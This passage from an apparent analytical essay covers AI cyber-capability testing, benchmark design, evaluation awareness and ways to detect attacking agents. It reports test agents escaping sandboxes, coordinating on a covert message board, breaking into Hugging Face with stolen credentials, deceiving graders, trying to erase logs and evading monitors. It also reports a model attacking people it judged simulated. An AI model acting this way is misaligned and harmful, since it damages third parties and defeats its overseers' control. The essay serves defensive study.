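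If providers were liable for every tester's mistake, they would have a reason to refuse access to outsiders or to insist on running the tests themselves. The public would then lose an independent check on the providers' claims.

Holding both responsible helps the victim in practice. A company whose database an agent has copied can't easily find out who left a connection open or who wrote the prompt. Under joint responsibility, it could claim its whole loss from either party and leave them to divide the bill. Anthropic's account partly supports this approach. Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the connections, watched the tests live and read the records more carefully, and that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This promise about repairs doesn't admit legal liability, but it is the right attitude, because if each organisation relies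 on the other to check, both may fail to.

Joint responsibility seems the fairest rule when a laboratory hires a tester, as Anthropic and OpenAI hired Irregular. It fits AISI less well, because a government institute that chooses its own network settings should answer for them unless the provider concealed something important about the model. Responsibility is easier to assign in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI was both the provider and the tester. Poor security on the victim's side, such as the weak passwords at some of the organisations, doesn't change much in any of these cases, because it doesn't give anyone permission to enter.

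A victim also has to learn what happened before it can claim anything. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that breach. Contracts between laboratories and testers could fill part of this gap by specifying who must notify third parties, how quickly, and who compensates them. OpenAI's August list of topics for review includes notification but doesn't mention compensation.

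## What a benchmark measures and what it can provoke

Containment limits where an agent can go during a test, but the design of the test affects how hard the agent tries to get out. Many capability tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Some choices that make a benchmark more informative, such as very hard tasks and large computing budgets, also make it more dangerous to run.

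### Three questions behind one score

The danger a model poses depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards on the released product hold, so a high cyber score alone doesn't measure it. A tester has to set the model up differently to test each of the three.

- A capability test needs the safeguards off, good tools, a generous budget and instructions that bring out the model's best work.
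- A propensity test needs the instructions and harness that the agent will have in real use, plus a chance to break a rule that nobody has asked it to break.
- A safeguard test needs the product exactly as customers get it, with people trying to get past its protections. It should also include legitimate requests, so that the tester can count false alarms.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that developers often test a model before they add safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release, because late training can change what the model can do. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

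A model can score very differently with and without safety filters. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 898 exploit-writing tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off, and it solved 120. With the default filters on, it solved none. The filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and in the rest it never got beyond initial exploration. We can learn little about the public product from the first result, or about the model's abilities from the second. The second isn't a full test of the safeguards either, because the researchers used ordinary prompts and didn't try to get past the filters. Neither result shows whether GPT-5.5 would attack a system outside its task.

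Capability and propensity are hard to separate completely. The filters were off, but the models were still trained to refuse some requests, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and stopped. Its runs cost about $3.40 per task, against $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Its lower score therefore partly reflects a readiness to give up, which is a weakness in a capability test but might have been desirable in OpenAI's sandbox in July.

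### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

The oldest design comes from hacking competitions called capture-the-flag. The tester hides a short secret text, the flag, where the agent can reach it only by solving a security problem. Success means submitting the right text, so a program can do the scoring. These sets are fairly small, with 40 tasks in Cybench and 200 in the NYU CTF benchmark. AISI has its own tasks, graded from apprentice to expert. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites AISI's finding that success on the apprentice tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks. The Decoder later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test suite, meaning they scored too high for it to measure their limits well.

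Puzzles take few resources to run and their results are easy to compare, but most involve small programs in which someone planted a flaw on purpose. The agent starts with the information that there is a flaw to find, which a real attacker often lacks. Solutions to old competitions are also on the internet, so a model's training data may include them.

Benchmarks built on known flaws use real software instead. *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark runs the input to check whether it does. In 2025 the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. Opus 4.6 did so well on CyberGym that, by May 2026, Wang and colleagues were using it to write inputs of this kind for their own benchmark and checking them by hand. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi,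 Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws in 139 projects and also tests whether an agent can find a flaw and write a patch for it.

CyberGym stops once the agent triggers a flaw, which may only crash the program. In ExploitGym, the agent gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn them into a working exploit. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each task has a flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second AI agent, the judge, then reads the record to check that the first one used the intended flaw.

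| Model | Flags captured | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes that survived standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The official score, in the middle column of figures, suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the flag count is a better guide to what an attacker could do. When an agent used another flaw, it had usually found a more powerful one nearby. For the last column, the researchers turned on protections that real systems normally have and repeated only the tasks each model had already solved. Most of the exploits then failed.

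The top two models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Mythos Preview had extra instructions, and its runs had only one judge, based on Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. When the researchers checked that judge against human experts on 58 runs, it was wrong twice, both times by accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. At that error rate, the count of 157 might be a few too high, but not by nearly enough to change the ranking.

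These scores are from May, with a limit of two hours per task. By July, OpenAI's models had together produced a correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks at least once. That total is not directly comparable with the May scores, because it pools every OpenAI model and every attempt, and OpenAI's version of the grader accepted the flag without checking how the agent got it.

The third design, the cyber range, is a simulated network in which the agent has to string many steps together. AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The tester can count full takeovers or steps completed, and counting steps allows comparison of models that never finish. In April, according to The Decoder, Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps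 on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos later completed both ranges.

Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and testers have no planned sequence of steps to score an agent against. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The success rates are uncertain because there were few runs. Even that model's 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty. The earlier 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, the progress is real, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

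*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* warns that benchmark scores share no common scale and don't measure the chance of a real attack. Mythos Preview's 17% on ExploitGym (157 tasks solved) may represent more skill than 73% on a set of puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers give their agents different tools and prompts, so even scores on the same puzzles may not be comparable.

### What went wrong with ExploitGym

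OpenAI was running ExploitGym when its agents broke out of their sandbox and got into Hugging Face. The sandbox and the model deserve blame first, but the benchmark also gave agents reasons to look for a way out.

The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board they had secretly set up. Some of this is unsurprising, because an agent that solves its task quickly doesn't need to ask for help. Still, a tester could have predicted from earlier scores alone which runs to watch.

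Nobody knows how many of the 198 tasks are impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws may not be exploitable at all, and they have decent reasons for not having a working exploit for every task. Writing exploits for hundreds of real flaws is extremely difficult, and a solution that doesn't exist can't leak into a model's training data. Deleting the unsolved tasks would be a mistake, because a benchmark needs tasks that current models fail in order to measure later ones.

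AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar problem with a cyber test that staff had accidentally misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Staff could fix the test once they noticed the mistake, but ExploitGym's testers had no way to tell a broken task from a hard one.

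A sensible compromise is to run the tasks with known solutions first, then run the unsolved ones separately with a smaller computing budget, tighter network rules and someone watching. However, a smaller budget can keep a tester from finding a model's limits. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing budget brought a roughly equal gain in performance on AISI's ranges, with no sign of a plateau. In a longer run of ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. But the agents behind most of the July incident were the ones using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and some moved on to riskier methods as they went. It would make sense to raise the budget in stages and read what a stuck agent has been doing before giving it more.

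Publishing the ExploitGym paper and code caused a different problem. After reaching the internet, some agents read both and learned that success required both the flag and the use of the intended flaw. Most of them already had the right flag, which was easy to work out from the public code. They believed that this wasn't enough, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases for days after they had a correct answer. OpenAI's own grader checked only the flag, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

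Graders should still be strict. Without the check on the intended flaw, GPT-5.5's official score would have been 210 instead of 120. The answers also shouldn't be recoverable from anything public. Each tester can generate secret flags for its own copy and keep the details of the grader from the agent. This makes cheating harder but doesn't remove the incentive. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber runs, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems that weren't the target. The rate of attempts showed no clear trend with capability. Because successful cheating looks just like skill, AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes a score.

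The last problem was that the agents had no good way to stop. Suppose a grader gives one point for a solved task and nothing otherwise. An agent with a 1% chance of success by some reckless method gains 0.01 points on average by trying it, so stopping is never the better choice. If a report that the task looks impossible earned 0.1 points, stopping would be better whenever the chance of success was below 10%. An agent could then collect points by giving up on every task, so the tester would have to mix in tasks with known solutions, where such a report earns nothing. The tester can publish the solved tasks and the reports separately, so that the reports don't count towards the capability score.

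OpenAI now trains models with graders that reward them for noticing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Training is probably the right place to teach this, since agents in a test mostly act on habits they already have. But Opus 4.7 shows the risk of overdoing it, because a model that learns to stop too soon will look less capable than it is.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and reassessed their design and the networks they run on. It could resume most of its testing at the start of October.

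### When the model suspects a test

OpenAI's test of how often agents attack infrastructure was a propensity test, and Anthropic ran another for the release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Pogorelec reported that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

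A drop from 39% to about 3% is large, and the obvious explanation is better training. But the model may also have guessed that it was in a test. This is called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend.)

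A low breakout rate proves little when the model nearly always suspects a test. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them and breaks out in 31. If suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, the true rate is 3.1%. If the model never breaks out when it's suspicious, all 31 cases come from the other 40 scenarios, and the rate when it believes the situation is real is about 78%. This is only an illustration, because the 96% suspicion rate and the 3.1% breakout rate come from different tests, and nothing suggests that the true rate is anywhere near 78%.

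Noticing a test is also different from acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not a model thinks it's in a test. An invariant model could be suspicious all the time and its scores would still be valid. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema rightly criticizes Anthropic for not saying in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. The figures also don't include Mythos 5, which we would need to judge the drop from 39%.

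A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can do the same thing outside a test. Good behaviour from a suspicious model deserves less weight, since it may last only as long as the suspicion.

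Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in such tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Both could easily be true. Testers could learn more by reporting the rate of bad behaviour separately for runs where the model showed signs of suspecting a test and runs where it didn't, though the second rate would be very uncertain if there were only a few such runs.

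The other approach is to make the test harder to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that does this by imitating real working environments. But models may get better at recognising tests faster than testers can disguise them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which examined how likely four models were to sabotage safety research, found that models could tell tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits on the company's conclusions: its models may be aware of tests more often than it believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities. The second would also affect capability scores, because a model that suspects a test could deliberately do badly.

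### From scores to decisions

Laboratories use these results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Most have published a framework with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger extra tests or protections. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds for cyber attacks as of January 2026. The table shortens them and includes only one of several levels for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last column is a judgement about which kind of test comes closest to each threshold.

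| Company | What the model would have to do | Closest kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Trial with such people |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Simulated networks, tasks on real software |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | None measures this directly |
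| Meta | Take over a well-protected, company-sized network from start to finish | Simulated networks |
| Microsoft | Help people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Trial with such people |
| OpenAI | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Simulated networks, tasks on real software |

The thresholds mostly reflect two worries, that a model will let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and that it will carry them out alone. None of the benchmarks above measures the first, because they test an agent without a person. Measuring it requires a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary resources such as a search engine. These trials are slower, so laboratories may rely too heavily on the automatic benchmarks and learn mostly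 about the second worry. The frameworks also barely cover highly skilled groups, such as state hackers, who may gain less from a model but can do the most harm with it.

Zero Energy is probably the closest public test of Meta's threshold. But it is small and has no defenders, so two careful people could see 12 successes out of 12 and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

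The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against relying on any single test. It recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence and check whether the model is much better than other available resources at the steps that usually hold attackers back, such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware or spreading through a network. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough, and that words such as "significant" are open to interpretation.

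The advice to weigh all the evidence together is sound, since every score has flaws. It also suits the companies that wrote it, because it lets a developer reach almost any conclusion. A developer could reduce that freedom by writing down, before the tests, which results would count as crossing the threshold. It could still depart from the plan but would have to explain why.

### Releasing the tasks

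Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets other people check the scores, find broken tasks and graders that accept the wrong thing, and run models that the original researchers left out. Wang and colleagues packaged ExploitGym so that others could repeat their experiments. This matters more than usual because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees co-wrote the paper. The academics designed the benchmark and the method, but the companies helped run some of the experiments on their own models.

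An open benchmark also exposes its answers. If a model trains on text that includes the tasks or their solutions, its score goes up without any gain in skill, which the Frontier Model Forum calls contamination. Testers can partly check for this by using flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. For example, Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 solved a task based on a flaw from October 2025, which was too recent for the model to have known about. Agents can also look for the answers during the test, as they did in the July incident.

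A public benchmark can also be used for training. Its realistic targets and automatic grader are suited to reinforcement learning, so anyone with enough computing power could use them to make an open-weight model better at writing exploits. This risk is easy to overstate for ExploitGym, because its vulnerabilities come largely from public bug trackers and the developers of a strong model could build a similar benchmark. The risk would be more serious for a benchmark that included working exploits.

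Keeping a benchmark private solves only part of the problem, because outsiders would have to take the tester's word for the scores, and private files can leak. OpenAI reports that during the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

It seems best for researchers to publish the method, the scores and a sample of older tasks, and to share the rest only with testers whose identity they have checked. The solutions and the secrets behind the flags should stay private even from these testers. Researchers also have to replace tasks as they leak, which used to be slow and expensive. Shi and colleagues now use an automated process, with help from AI agents, to turn public records of flaws into test environments. If this works well, a benchmark could replace its tasks every few months, and an agent that found the old answers would gain very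 little from them.

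## How an attacking agent is detected

Detection means noticing that an agent is attacking or has left its scope, and it is separate from blocking. A gate or classifier has to assess an action before it takes effect, while a detector can combine weak signs from many actions over time and alert a person to investigate.

If blocking an attacking agent doesn't alert anyone, the block only delays it. When OpenAI's network rules stopped an agent from reaching the internet on 9 July 2026, the agent found another way out, and the company began responding ten days later.

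Even an unreliable detector is worth having, because a break-in takes many steps. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of noticing each step. If the chances are independent, an agent that needs 20 steps gets through unnoticed about 36% of the time. At 10% per step, that falls to 12%. In a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite modelling research that also found that modest improvements in detection can sharply cut an attacker's chance of success. The gain is smaller if the steps all look harmless for the same reason, because a detector that misses one will tend to miss the rest.

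### Three places to look

Suppose an agent is guessing passwords on the florist's site. Three parties could notice, and each sees something different.

The model's provider sees the conversation and the account behind it. It can also see whether the same account is attacking forty other shops, which no single shop can see. But the provider sees nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and only part of the attack if the attacker spreads the work over several companies' models.

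When an agent is being tested, the tester can observe it more closely than anyone else, by recording every command, all the network traffic and often the model's written reasoning. The tester can also switch the agent off.

The florist sees only a series of failed logins. This is the least informative view, but it's the only one that doesn't depend on whose model the attacker uses. Detecting attacks this way is also getting harder. Much security software looks for traces of earlier attacks, such as a known malicious file, but an agent can write new code each time. In 2025 Google documented malware that used a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. Other software looks for departures from normal activity, but an agent can use the same administrative tools as the company's staff and AI agents. Human attackers do this too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the security firm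 CrowdStrike's finding that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 used no malware.

### What providers have found by watching accounts

The best-known attack that an AI provider has detected is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's own coding agent, so the company could see the whole campaign.

Some later attackers have combined models from different developers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's models. In another campaign, the attackers used the open-weight model DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder work. Each provider in such a case may see only requests that look fairly ordinary.

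The providers' public reports on these attacks are hard to use as evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that Anthropic gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state and never defined its claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. That figure may leave out the work of the people who built the attack system. Anthropic and Google also name the product the attackers used, such as Claude Code or Gemini, but not the model version. The reports are also slow to appear. OpenAI publishes every few months, and Anthropic's report came out about two months after it detected the campaign.

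The reports show that account monitoring can catch a large operation. We can't use them to estimate what share of attacks it catches, because nobody knows how many the providers missed, and the providers choose which cases to publish.

### Agent identifiers

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed five mechanisms to improve detection. Agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, so that break-in is a useful test of the proposals.

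The first is an agent identifier, a digital credential that an agent shows to every service it contacts. It contains a lasting number that the service can verify and a description of who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it is allowed to do. A registry records whether the credential is still valid.

Suppose a hospital's agent has a credential that only allows it to submit claims to an insurer. If the agent starts asking for patients' old records, the insurer can see that something is wrong and knows which hospital to call. A missing or invalid credential is a weaker signal, but a security team can use it to decide which traffic to examine first.

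This requires agent makers to issue the credentials, services to demand them, and someone trustworthy to run the registry. Several incompatible formats already exist. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest starting with critical infrastructure, especially health care and finance, where regulators could require identifiers. Privacy law may limit how long a service can keep the records.

An attacker who runs their own model will usually have no identifier, and one who steals a valid credential will look legitimate. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may be indistinguishable from a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 6 of 30 web-using agents already imitated human traffic, though not for attacks.

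Identifiers probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much. OpenAI's agents got in with real users' credentials, and a site that serves so much automated traffic can't treat every unidentified program as an intruder. Like scope checks, identifiers mostly help catch honest people's agents that have strayed or been hijacked.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or password, that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Almost anyone who does touch it is doing something they shouldn't, so honeypots produce far fewer false alarms than searching ordinary traffic for rare attacks. A company can also place decoys outside the permitted scope of its own agents, to alert it when an agent leaves that scope.

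Decoys often fool human attackers. In one experiment, 130 professional red teamers attacked a network that contained both real and fake systems, and 52% of their commands went to the fakes. Only one of about 60 participants correctly identified a decoy. Fake credentials are especially hard to recognise, because the attacker has to use one to find out whether it works. The software company Grafana Labs caught a real attacker this way when the intruder tested a batch of stolen cloud credentials that included a fake one.

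There is much less evidence about AI attackers. In the main field study, Palisade Research added two tests to a decoy server. The first hid an instruction in the text the server displays. A conventional bot ignores such text, and a person is unlikely to obey it, but a language model may. The second measured how quickly the visitor replied, since a model answers much faster than a person can type. By early 2026 the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. The researchers identified 14 possible AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them.

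These numbers could be wrong in either direction. With 21 million attempts, a test that wrongly flagged one in a million would produce 21 false agents, more than the 14 that Palisade found. The 11 unconfirmed cases are therefore very weak evidence, and it was sensible to require both tests. The numbers could also be too low, because the decoy was a low-value target of the kind that mostly attracts automatic scanners, and the tests detect only fully autonomous agents, not people who use AI for part of an attack.

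The undercount may also get worse as models improve. The first test is a prompt injection, and newer models are better at ignoring those, so the test is less likely to detect a more capable attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues read the low count as a sign that autonomous hacking agents were "not yet a significant force". That reading was reasonable in the spring, but the count predates the summer's incidents and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September.

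An attacker who recognises a decoy can avoid it or feed it false information. A badly isolated decoy can also give the attacker a way into the real network. But an organisation can set up a honeypot without anyone else's agreement, which is a great practical advantage over the other mechanisms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that Palisade's server cost about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run, and that fake credentials and files cost about $50 to set up and $1,200 a year to run. Pooling results across organisations would reveal more, such as one agent attacking many targets.

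This method looks well suited to catching the July agents. One of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts worked and posted them on a message board for the others. A decoy among the credentials would probably have raised an alarm as soon as the agent checked it. OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. I think these give a tester the most benefit for the effort of the five mechanisms.

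### Automated triage

Most security teams have more alerts than they can read. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study that found an average of 4,484 alerts a day per security centre, 67% of which went unreviewed. In some centres, up to 99% of alerts are false. Automated triage uses a language model to sort alerts, discard the obvious false alarms and connect the rest.

Connecting signals produces no new signal, but it can reveal an attack in signals the team would have ignored. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents this way. It uses language models to sort its security data, and the connection between several signals, rather than any one of them, revealed the break-in.

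In controlled tests, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were more accurate. In a simulated exercise, an AI assistant halved the number of alerts that people had to review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The analysts checked everything at first and handed over routine decisions only after the assistant had proved reliable. However, independent evaluations in real security centres are still scarce, and Hugging Face's success is a single case with no count of false alarms.

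Using AI models to triage alerts depends on AI companies working with defenders, partly because the models have to be able to read attack data without refusing. Triage could fail if the model dismisses a real attack, or if an attacker plants text in the logs that influences its judgement. A badly designed system might also learn to reduce the number of alerts instead of finding attacks. In power plants and factories, triage is harder because the same alarm can mean an intruder, a broken pump or a normal change in the process.

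### Shared alerts and an exchange

The last two mechanisms are ways for organisations to share information. An alert standard would give providers a common format for describing an attack by an agent: the exact model, the software around it, how much of the work it did alone and how to recognise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts to focus on details an attacker can't easily change. An agent can switch to a new internet address in seconds, but it has fewer alternatives to a particular method or tool.

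Model providers would have to issue the alerts, and an industry group would have to write the standard. Mittelsteadt and colleagues prefer the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains several technical standards for agents, to the Frontier Model Forum, because the Forum is small and entirely American. Alerts lose their value if companies don't publish them, or if attackers read them and adapt before defenders do.

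The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would go further by having model and cloud providers pool their raw signals, so that analysts could piece together an attack spread over several companies. In a study cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, researchers who divided malicious coding tasks between two models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. A provider that sees only part of a task has little reason to be suspicious.

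One precedent is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight online fraud. It grew from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the recipient. A similar programme for American electricity companies covers about 70% of the North American market. But an exchange for agent attacks would handle people's conversations with chatbots, so privacy law is a serious obstacle. Competition law and the companies' reluctance to reveal their own failures are also serious obstacles. The exchange would be a tempting target for attackers, and it would have little information about those who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

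The July incident is a good argument for both ideas. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had half of the evidence, and if Hugging Face already had the server name on 16 July, a system that compared such details automatically could have made the connection about four days sooner.

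### How long detection took in the summer of 2026

The table compares four organisations. The delay runs from the start of the harmful activity until someone recognised it as a problem that needed stopping.

| Organisation | Where it was looking | Delay before noticing | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At the target | At most five days | About two days |
| OpenAI | In its own test environment | Eleven days after the agents got out | About a day for the test, six days for the main model |
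| AISI | In its own test environment | Three days | About an hour |
| Anthropic | In records of tests run with Irregular | About three months for the earliest run | The runs had already ended |

The figure for Hugging Face is a limit, because the company said only, in its 16 July disclosure, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The main attack began on 11 July. The two-day figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

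It is striking that the victim, with the poorest view, noticed before OpenAI, which had every command on record. OpenAI wasn't short of signals either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or didn't act on:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
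- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and learned about the message board, but advised that the run could continue.
- On 5 July, another alert followed the failure of the package service, but testing resumed two days later.

The decisive alert came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting, and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Agents in other runs triggered it by using internal accounts in unusual ways while attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

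*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, says that staff saw the message board and decided not to halt the work or tell their superiors. OpenAI's milder explanation is that nobody yet understood what the message board implied, and that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert didn't know about the board. It is unclear from the public record whether the inaction in late May was a decision or an oversight, but the advice on 27 June was clearly a decision. Either way, the sensors worked several times, and people failed to respond properly to the results.

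### Reading the model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring means automatically reading a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. It is appealing because an agent may write down a plan before carrying it out. When an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, its reasoning included the words "Could communicate by uploading note".

OpenAI says that its reasoning monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the company's review of past runs found that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders. Some agents also tried to erase or alter their own records, but none of the attempts that OpenAI saw affected the logs its monitors read.

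However, the company made this claim after it knew what had happened. It acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, and almost any detector will catch an incident that its designers have already studied. It is harder to show that the monitor would have flagged few other runs that month and that staff would have read its alerts. Staff had already let testing continue after three warnings, so a fourth might not have changed much.

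In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. A monitor that would have worked on OpenAI's agents in July, which wrote out much of their reasoning, may therefore work less well on their successors. Monitoring actions alone isn't an easy substitute. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier ones. These models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether they would try to escape unprompted. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

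Testers should keep reading agents' reasoning while it remains informative, but they shouldn't treat a clean transcript as proof of good behaviour. Network logs and decoys don't depend on what a model writes. Hugging Face caught the agents without access to their reasoning.

### From alarm to halt

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can show that an alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue once they knew what had caused the alert. Under the new rule, knowing the cause wouldn't be enough, because the alert was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a network scan might not be rated that severe.

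In November the company said that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Those 35 seconds are counted from the order, so most of the delay will still come from people. If the roughly 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log were spread evenly over the three days from 11 to 13 July, the agents produced about 120 in half an hour and two or three in 35 seconds. Stopping the agents after half an hour would have been much better than after eleven days, but it requires someone to be awake, and the main attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face now alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

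Stopping the model doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used them to regain administrator control. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Staff also had to rebuild the affected computing cluster because they could no longer trust it.

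## Whether to publish how agents fail

Publishing how an agent gets past a boundary can help others close the gap, but attackers can read it too. The usual answer in computer security is coordinated disclosure, which means first telling whoever can fix the flaw, then publishing after an agreed time. This works well when somebody can fix the flaw, which isn't the case for many findings about agents.

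### Three kinds of finding

One party is usually responsible for fixing a flaw in a program. If a tester finds a bug in the software behind a bakery's ordering site, the company that makes the software can write a patch, which removes the bug for every shop that installs the patch.

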